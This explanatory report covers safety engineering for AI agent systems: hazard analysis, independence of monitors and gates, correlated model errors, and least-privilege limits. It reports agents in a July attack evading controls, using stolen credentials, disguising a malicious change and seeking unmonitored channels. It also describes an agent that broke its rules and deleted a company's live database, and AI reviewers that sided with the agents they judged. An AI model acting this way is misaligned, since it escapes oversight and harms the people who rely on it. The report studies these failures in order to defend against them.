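The usual alternatives start from failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a table that lists each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences of each failure. A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted event, such as a tank overflowing, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

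Both analyze a system's parts separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. Agents that share a stock record and respond to one another's orders break all three assumptions.

An FMEA of the retailer's system would have rows for the gate crashing, the stock record being wrong and an agent ordering the wrong product. None of these happens in the coffee example. An experienced analyst could still think of duplicate orders and add them to a fault tree, but nothing in the method would prompt the analyst to do so. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case on car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries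 sailed, the devices worked exactly as designed and disabled the cars, which then could not be driven off. The ferry system was at a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Failure-based methods also depend on estimates of how often things fail. These rates are hard to estimate for software and people, whose mistakes do not follow a stable random pattern, and even estimates for hardware can be badly wrong. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

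The older methods remain useful for systems whose main danger is a broken part. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguishes between unreliable and unsafe systems. FMEA finds failures whether or not they are dangerous, fault trees find dangerous failures, and STPA also covers dangers that involve no failure. A fault tree is especially good at showing dependence between checks. At Buncefield, it would have shown that all three alarms relied on the same gauge, which had stuck. It can also combine failure rates into an overall probability where good rates exist, while the basic STPA steps do not estimate likelihood. The retailer could use STPA to identify the checks it needs and a fault tree to see whether one fault could disable several of them.

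The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is encouraging but comes largely from its developers. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison it found all the causes the older methods found and more, at lower cost. MIT's list describes a blind comparison from 2022, in which separate expert teams analysed an industrial system without knowing that its flaws had already caused an accident. The STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the accident. The other team missed them using HAZOP, a method that looks for deviations from normal operation. In a 2021 trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, although the staff described STPA as a complement to existing work. Thomas co-authored both studies, and neither involved AI agents.

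### A hazard analysis of an AI company

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Carlucci and colleagues published an analysis of a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's software. They based the company on public material, mainly the safety policies, risk reports and model documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with laws such as California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models.

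The imaginary company already has many safeguards. Automated monitors examine the agent's activity, people audit some of the results, and reviewers read code before it enters the company's software. Unusual commands usually require approval, and at least some agents run in sandboxes. Carlucci and colleagues asked whether people could still lose control, meaning they could no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

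One of the researchers' three methods, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), looks for what is missing from a description of how a system is meant to be run. No AI company publishes a complete description, so the researchers wrote one from public sources and turned it into a table of 21 rows. Each row lists a controller, its control action, the thing it controls and the feedback it receives.

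This produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe day-to-day controls such as monitoring and code review fairly well, and most of the gaps there concern whether they are sufficient, for example whether people can review code as fast as agents write it. The documents have much less about who is responsible for what. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
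- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The sources also do not specify who writes the rules enforced by the sandbox, access controls, automated security tests and list of permitted commands. Code reviewers look at changes one at a time, so a long series of small exceptions could weaken security without anyone noticing the total effect.

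Another finding is that a named safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but no named counterpart can reduce that use. The imbalance may be smaller than it seems, because the same table allows the officer to restrict deployment as part of general decisions about scaling. But it is clear that no one has been assigned the authority to pause or restrict a model already in use. This matters most in an emergency, when there is no time to work out who may decide.

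These are gaps in what companies publish, and the companies may well have assigned all these tasks internally. Any company can repeat the exercise for itself by naming who is responsible for each task. The retailer could ask who is allowed to raise its agents' $5,000 order limit, and who can lower it again overnight.

For the STPA part, Carlucci and colleagues used a simple control structure with a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions. In the case they discuss most, the safety team shuts the agent down too late, either because the company's decision procedure is slow or because the warning is stuck in a queue. The delay between the agent's action and the human response makes a correct command useless, even though nothing has broken.

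The third method, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), looks at how ordinary variation in people's and systems' work can combine to cause harm. It is the best of the three at explaining how good safeguards weaken over time. For example, staff grant exceptions without withdrawing them and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the number of code changes grows and the review requirements stay the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them are made under the same pressure to work faster and deal with fewer alerts, so the safeguards weaken together.

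This is a slow form of common-cause failure. If the retailer's staff raise the order limit, relax the gate and silence a noisy monitor, the same bad order may eventually pass all three checks. Safeguards can also become outdated as soon as a company installs a new model, if it keeps monitors tuned to the old one. As an agent writes more of a company's code and tests, the company increasingly judges the agent's new work against work the agent did earlier. Human reviewers may not correct this if they rely on the agent's explanation of its code.

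Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM is supposed to use observations of real work, but they had only public accounts of how the work should happen. They also acknowledge that they have not confirmed that the erosion they describe occurs, and that other analysts could reasonably have chosen different losses, boundaries and controllers and identified different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings, because that would require incident records and other data that only the companies have.

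The July attack shows two further limits. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, not deliberately working around the controls as OpenAI's agents did. The STPA diagram has only one agent, so it could not show agents helping one another, although the background description mentions that models may discover unmonitored channels. A company with many agents would need to include more than one in its diagram.

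### From hazards to rules for an agent's tools

STPA is also useful on the much smaller scale of one agent and its tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using tools that list events, change them and send emails. When a user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment, without any of the tools malfunctioning.

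To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. Leaking private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and so is notifying the other attendees late, because they value being told promptly. The researchers derive precise rules from these losses. The agent must not email anyone information that should be kept private from them, and it must email each attendee after every change to an event.

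They propose that software outside the agent intercept every tool call and enforce these rules. The software would always block some combinations of calls, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and refer uncertain ones to the user. Users would then see fewer approval requests, which should help because people approve them so readily.

So far, Doshi and colleagues have tested the idea only in a formal model. A program searched all possible sequences of actions up to a certain length. It quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but none when the rules were in place. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, since the software can't protect the appointment if nothing marks it as private. The guarantee also covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. For example, rules about one agent's calls would not prevent the duplicate coffee orders, because each agent places only one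 order.

### Letting language models do the analysis

STPA is laborious. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis produced about 250 possible causes for 22 unsafe control actions. A language model generated the causes, the researchers checked them, and a second instance of the model sorted them into 35 general patterns. The researchers warn that a model can skew which scenarios people consider, so they present the patterns as candidates rather than a complete list.

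The argument for using a model is that it can quickly produce many possibilities for engineers to judge. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, object that researchers have ignored the hazards of the analysis tool itself. The tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", or leave no record of how it reached its results.

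To solve this, they built an STPA tool and applied STPA to the tool itself. The resulting rules require the tool, for instance, to log every model call and to withhold finished reports with unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a reason to release them. Ordinary code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping entries, but the model also drafts the list of controllers, and the code creates no entries for any controller the model omits.

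Results depended heavily on the model. When two stronger models analysed the tool's own design, their output covered all 8 rules for running the tool and 18 of the 21 rules for writing the analysis. Two weaker models covered 3 and 12, respectively. These scores are based on word matching, so they measure whether a topic came up, not whether the analysis was correct. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier improvement in coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions.

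If a company uses the same model to run its purchasing agents and to list their hazards, the model may overlook the same problems in both tasks. It is probably safer for people who know the business to name the losses and draw the control structure, because a mistake there affects every later step. A model, preferably a different one from the agents', can then suggest entries for the long tables, and people can correct them.

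## Making a check independent of the agents it covers

The hazard analysis gives the retailer a list of constraints, such as "the gate must use supplier records that purchasing agents cannot change". The retailer will want several checks for the more serious hazards, because any single check can fail. How much the extra checks help depends mostly on whether one cause can defeat them all, and the process industries have a simple way to calculate this.

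### What a shared cause costs

*Layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) starts with how often a dangerous event occurs. It multiplies this frequency by each protective layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work on an occasion that calls for it. Suppose the retailer's agents receive 10 fake invoices a year that are good enough to fool them. The order gate misses one in ten (0.1), a monitor that can still cancel the payment misses one in ten (0.1), and the bank's fraud check misses one in a hundred (0.01). The expected number of successful frauds is

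10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or one in a thousand years. But suppose the gate and the monitor look up suppliers in the same database, and the fraudster has got a fake entry into it. Every invoice that gets past the gate then also gets past the monitor, so the two count as one layer:

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year.

The risk is ten times as high, although each check is exactly as good as before and the retailer still pays for three.

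AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists independence first among the seven core attributes it uses in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* explains that a layer gets credit only if it is independent of the other layers and of the event that starts the trouble. With AI agents, that event is often the agent's own bad judgment. If an agent accepts a fake invoice as real, a gate that runs the same model on the same invoice will probably accept it too.

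The same paper objects that this all-or-nothing rule can mislead in both directions. Treating partly dependent layers as independent is too optimistic, and ignoring one of them may be too pessimistic. The *beta-factor model* gives an answer in between. It assumes that a fraction β of each check's failures come from causes that disable both checks, while the rest happen separately. If each check fails with probability p, both fail together with probability

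((1 − β)p)² + βp.

The squared term is the probability that two separate failures coincide, and βp is the probability of a shared one. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both checks fail together with probability of about 0.0011. For two fully independent checks, that probability would be 0.0001, so even a modest amount of sharing makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely.

More than 90% of that 0.0011 comes from the shared cause, so a third check of the same kind would only reduce the total from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving β instead would reduce it to 0.00059. The retailer would do better to make its two checks less alike than to buy another copy.

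Both calculations assume that each dangerous event tests the checks only once, but an agent may keep trying. A gate that fails at random on one attempt in a hundred has a 63% chance of letting at least one of a hundred attempts through. For agents as persistent as those in the Hugging Face attack, the frequency in the LOPA formula has to count attempts rather than tasks. The values here are invented, and finding real ones requires testing.

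### Five forms of independence

A check can depend on the agents it covers, or on another check, in at least five ways. For each, the table lists a sign that a reviewer could look for.

| Form of independence | What the check needs | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Design or model | A different design, or a different model, from the agent's | Check and agent make the same mistakes on the same cases |
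| Information | A source of facts that the agent does not write or select | One false record or persuasive account misleads every check |
| Permissions | Settings, logs and logins that the agent cannot reach | An agent could edit the check's rules or records, or switch it off |
| Infrastructure | Its own machines, network routes and supporting services | One outage or break-in disables the check and frees the agent |
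| Authority and incentives | The power to act, and no stake in approving | Correct alerts lead to nothing, or the party under review sets the terms |

A check that is independent in one way may not be independent in others. The three alarms at Buncefield had separate settings, but they all took their readings from the same gauge, which stuck.

### Different design or model

An identical backup protects against parts that break at random, but not against a mistake in the design. On its first flight (Ariane 501), on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical units for measuring its position and motion, one active and one on standby. According to the Inquiry Board's report, the software in both tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The code came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept that number smaller. The backup failed first, and the active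 unit failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

The board criticised the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures, for which an identical spare is a sensible remedy. Similarly, a second copy of the retailer's purchasing model could take over if the first crashed, but it would be poor at checking the first one's decisions.

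An obvious improvement is to have different people write each copy. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random test cases. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*).

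In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent product, model and programming language, drawn from five products, 23 models and three languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

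The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Most of the faulty ones measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies, writing in different programming languages, made this mistake.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, apparently because most of their members shared the same mistake, which voting could not remove.

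In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs don't fail independently. Across twelve models and 224 programming problems, letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%.

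A company that needs extreme reliability can't establish that a check is independent of the agents it covers by running more tests. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

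A language model that serves as a gate or monitor needs to catch the mistakes of the agent it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

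Models had more errors in common when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has stated any connection between the two. So different supplier names are weak evidence that two models are different.

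A judge that shares a model's mistake marks that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

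Those models are old, but the pattern holds for recent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers correctly 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With an error rate of about 8%, when one of them is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time. That corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6 in the beta-factor model. Adding a second one of these models as a judge would reduce the chance of an undetected error from 8% to about 5%, whereas adding an independent judge would reduce it to 0.6%.

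Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving two different prompts to each of five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The judges had a correlation of 0.21, and their votes contained as much separate evidence as those of about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. These equivalents do not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

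Other studies show how this affects voting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about 2.2 votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of fifteen models gave the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

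Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less alike. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. This did not always make majority votes more accurate. The combined panel was right 91.5% of the time on the general test, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a safety test, it scored 71.3% to their 68.0%, but neither score is good enough for a check that has to work alone.

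Instead of using a majority vote, the retailer could refer an order to an employee whenever any judge objects. A weaker but different judge could then catch something the best one misses, and could never outvote the best one's objection. This would also cause more false alarms, which matters because people stop reading requests when they get too many.

It might be better to use a check that is not a language model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human range compares people with each other, so it doesn't show how often a person would share a model's mistake. But for some hazards, a different kind of check clearly makes sense. For example, a fixed limit of $5,000 per order applies no matter what the agent argues.

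### Separate information

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a protective function depends on one source of information. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee on Lion Air Flight 610, the aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Five months later, a crash in Ethiopia that also involved false readings from one sensor killed 157.

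The second sensor was already on board, and comparing the two would have revealed the fault. Boeing's revised software compares them. The accident also shows that a check able to act on bad information can be worse than no check. If the retailer let a monitor cancel orders whenever the stock record showed a surplus, an error in that record could empty the shelves.

With AI agents, the unreliable source is often the agent's own account of what it is doing. When METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the July attack, they found that it would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another AI analyst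 to review the case, and it suggested that the first report might have been too harsh because the attacking agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

METR's chief scientist Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished. METR worries that its report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. Better prompts helped somewhat. METR believes human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although they could not have read so much material in six days.

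These analysts lacked independence in two ways. They took their information from the agents' transcripts, and they ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. It is impossible to tell from this case which of these made them credulous. METR could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it, but saw no specific sign of this.

The retailer's monitors can still use what agents write, since the agents' reasoning was some of the best evidence of their intentions in July. But factual claims in that reasoning need confirmation from another source. If an agent writes that a supplier has changed its bank account, the gate should look for the change in records that the supplier confirmed through another channel. A gate could also judge the order before reading the agent's explanation, so that a persuasive explanation has less influence on what it looks for.

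### Separate permissions and infrastructure

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. The standard analysis is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings were unsafe. The Therac-25's designers left much of this protection to the software that also ran the machine.

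The Therac-20 had some of the same software faults, but there they only blew fuses and annoyed the operators, because hardware interlocks prevented an overdose. This makes the two machines close to a controlled comparison. The interlocks had looked redundant because the software seemed to work, which was partly because they masked its errors. The manufacturer's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a justification.

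A company could repeat this mistake by moving a spending cap from its bank into the agent's own software because no agent has ever hit the cap. It would be wise to see how often an old check has blocked something before removing it.

Running a gate on its own server does not make it independent if the agents can edit the file that holds its rules. To find such cases, the retailer can list every login that can change, silence or delete part of a check, and ask whether an agent could obtain any of them. It should consider what an agent could reach after breaking into a neighbouring system, as well as what the settings allow. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials that nobody had meant to give them, for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring.

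Independence is one of the main lessons in OpenAI's technical report on the attack. OpenAI calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that a group of agents would have to get around all of them at once. It also expects agents to search for weak points quickly and thoroughly, and to attack the controls themselves.

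To do this, OpenAI's plan requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, which separate it from the computer underneath. Two layers of network control restrict the code, one at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster, so breaking the first does not open the second. Further controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services agents can still reach, because a shared service was the way around the old boundary.

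The plan assumes that any single workload, service or machine may already be compromised, which is the right assumption after July. But the description comes from OpenAI, and two layers are only as separate as the people, logins and software that manage them. If one administrator account can change both network layers, an agent that obtains that account can bypass both.

A check can also lose its independence after a company has set it up. OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise from human error or from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. At the retailer, for example, a developer might connect the monitor to the purchasing system's login service to save employees a password. One stolen administrator login could then affect both the monitor and the purchasing system, even though the company's diagram of its checks would look the same as before.

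### Separate authority and incentives

A check can be right and still have no effect. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to its cause, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

Incentives matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose the retailer's purchasing manager earns a bonus for low prices and also sets the order gate's thresholds. Every order the gate holds takes up the manager's time and may lose a discount, while the frauds it prevents never appear in the figures. The manager therefore has more reason to loosen the gate than to tighten it. Having the finance department set the thresholds would separate the decision from the bonus.

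Outside reviewers can have similar difficulties. The article in The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, limited it to the week of the attack, and let the investigators study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. The agreed scope excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, which had a researcher on the investigation, said that this break-in was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

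METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It says its work relies on good relationships with companies. It knew it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced its judgment calls about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI. Still, the report gives better grounds for trusting what METR found than for assuming there were no problems where it was not allowed to look.

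### Whether more safeguards can make things worse

Some accident researchers doubt that adding safeguards reliably makes a system safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to react. A safety device adds parts, and so more interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added for safety came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

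In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discusses guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes two ways extra protection can backfire, besides common-cause failures. People may do their own job less carefully because they rely on others to catch mistakes, and organisations may take greater risks because they feel protected. Adding guards also raises the chance that one of them is working for the thieves.

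A monitor that reads every message and can stop every agent would give an attacker who took it over a great deal of control. An employee who knows that two AI models have already approved an order may approve it after only a glance.

Researchers of high-reliability organisations, such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded that overlapping human checks can work well where training is constant and people report mistakes freely. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared this view with Perrow's, using the history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found that the record supported Perrow more. The cases on either side don't show what would happen in an ordinary company that runs purchasing agents. Such a company is unlikely to have the discipline of an aircraft carrier, but it can usually stop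 and wait without serious harm.

Another reply is that carelessness would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of adding a check. Two independent checks that each miss one dangerous event in ten let through 1% of them, and a third such check reduces this to 0.1%. For the third to do more harm than good through carelessness alone, the failure rate of all three would have to more than double, to over 21%. This could happen with human reviewers, whose attention does decline that much, but a bank's spending limit seems unlikely to fail more often because another check was added.

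Sagan's point about greater risk-taking is harder to answer, because risk-taking makes dangerous events more frequent without changing the checks. If the retailer responds to its new check by letting agents handle ten times as many risky orders, the expected number of losses returns to where it started. Companies often add safeguards so that they can give agents more freedom. That may be reasonable, but the company then gains productivity from the new check instead of safety.

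The objection about complexity is strongest against elaborate checks that resemble existing ones. A third language model that reads the same transcript adds expense and false alarms, requires more access, and probably catches little that is new. The objection is much weaker against a simple limit that the bank enforces, because such a limit has few ways to interact with anything else. Before adding a check, the retailer should be able to name a failure that it would catch and the existing checks would miss, and say what new access it needs to catch that failure.

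## Limiting what each agent is allowed to do

Of the four kinds of check, limits are the easiest to make independent, because they work the same way whatever the agent does or writes. The retailer can set them before an agent starts, by deciding what the agent can access, how much it can do before somebody intervenes, and how much of its authority it can pass on.

### Access only to what the task needs

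*Least privilege* is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. An incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments, shows why this matters. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, who was at his computer when it happened.

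An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of PocketOS's system for trying out changes. It ran into mismatched login details and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

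According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also permitted every other operation on Railway, including deletion. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken them and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. An agent's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the rules did not prevent the deletion, and a token that worked only for domains would have.

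Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that Railway had always carried out commands from programs at once, because customers' automated scripts rely on this. Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but programs had no such safeguard, even though they can make hasty deletions much faster than people. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion. Tom's Hardware thought that Railway's post appeared to accept some of the blame. The delay makes a mistaken deletion reversible, but it doesn't limit what a token can do. An agent with an overly broad token could still cause harm that no delay would undo, such as sending customer records to an outsider.

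The retailer can avoid this by limiting what each login allows and how long it lasts. For a coffee order, it could issue a login that lets the agent check the coffee stock and order up to $5,000 from approved coffee suppliers, and that expires when the order is complete or after an hour. The agent could not use it to delete records or change a supplier's bank details. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this kind of just-in-time access for high-stakes work, because an outsider who deceives an agent can misuse any valid login it holds. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, they would let agents keep standing permissions.

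They also want actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database, making a trade or sending an email, to be treated more strictly than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. The retailer can often make its actions reversible by archiving records instead of deleting them, paying after delivery, and choosing suppliers that allow cancellations for a day. This may cost a little more per order, but it gives monitors time to intervene.

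Limits also have to apply to individual operations within a tool. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to permit only reading. The retailer would have to set finer limits in the stock database itself, or use software that checks each action against rules, like the system Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe in *Agentao*.

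In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider natural language too ambiguous to enforce security by itself, even though limits would be easier to write in plain English. "Sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. In their example, the user of a flight-booking agent could give it a credit card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but then keeping to it would depend on the agent. It is safer for the booking service to store the card and enforce a spending limit.

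South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user corrects and ordinary software then enforces. The rules would mainly restrict access to resources, such as folders, databases and websites, because these are easier for software to list than every permissible task. The user's review is the weak point, because the rules for a large company may be long, and an employee who skims them could approve a translation that allows too much.

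### How much an agent can do before someone intervenes

PocketOS lost its database through a single command, so a cap on the number of actions would not have helped. Purchasing agents are more likely to do harm by repeating a mistake, and the retailer can calculate the most it could lose that way. This *exposure* is the number of agents, times the orders each may place in an hour, times the maximum value of an order, times the hours until someone intervenes:

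40 × 6 × $5,000 × 0.5 = $600,000.

The calculation assumes that all 40 agents go wrong at the same time and spend up to their limits. This is more plausible if they run on the same model and read the same stock record. The final loss would be smaller if the retailer could cancel some orders or resell the goods.

Halving any factor halves the exposure, so the retailer should start with whichever is easiest to reduce. Suppose its records show that an agent usually places one order an hour and that nine orders in ten are below $1,000.

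| Change | Exposure | What it costs the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Run 20 agents instead of 40 | $300,000 | Half of its purchasing capacity |
| Intervene within 15 minutes instead of 30 | $300,000 | Staff ready to act at all hours |
| Allow 2 orders an hour instead of 6 | $200,000 | Some delay at busy times |
| Allow $1,000 per order instead of $5,000 | $120,000 | Employees approve the larger orders |
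| Apply both order caps | $40,000 | Some delay, and about 4 approvals an hour |

The two order caps interfere least with the agents' work because they mostly remove authority that the agents rarely use. Together they cut the exposure to a fifteenth. Four approvals an hour is few enough for an employee to read each order properly, although an urgent order might have to wait at night. The retailer could set a higher cap for the few products that it must keep in stock.

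The half hour is the least reliable of the four numbers because it is a guess about how quickly people will respond, while software can enforce the other three. After its alert of 19 July 2026, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents' runs. If the retailer took that long, its exposure under the original limits would be about $6.7 million.

A cap on each agent's total spending limits the loss even if nobody reacts. At $20,000 per agent per day, the 40 agents could spend at most $800,000 a day, compared with $28.8 million under the original limits. A cap on running time is also useful because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the July message board the longer they worked. Caps on individual agents would not prevent all 40 from each placing a modest order for the same coffee. Preventing that requires a cap on all the agents together.

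### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

The American brokerage Knight Capital had a spending limit in August 2012, but nothing enforced it, according to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

Knight's order-routing software ran on eight servers. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, and no one checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When trading began on 1 August, orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, so the server kept sending orders long after it should have stopped.

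While handling 212 customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted holdings and had sold another $3.15 billion in shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The software put trades that it could not match to a customer's order into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked this limit to anything that could block further orders. Averaged over the 45 minutes, its positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have taken effect almost immediately. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, staff tried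 to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function there too.

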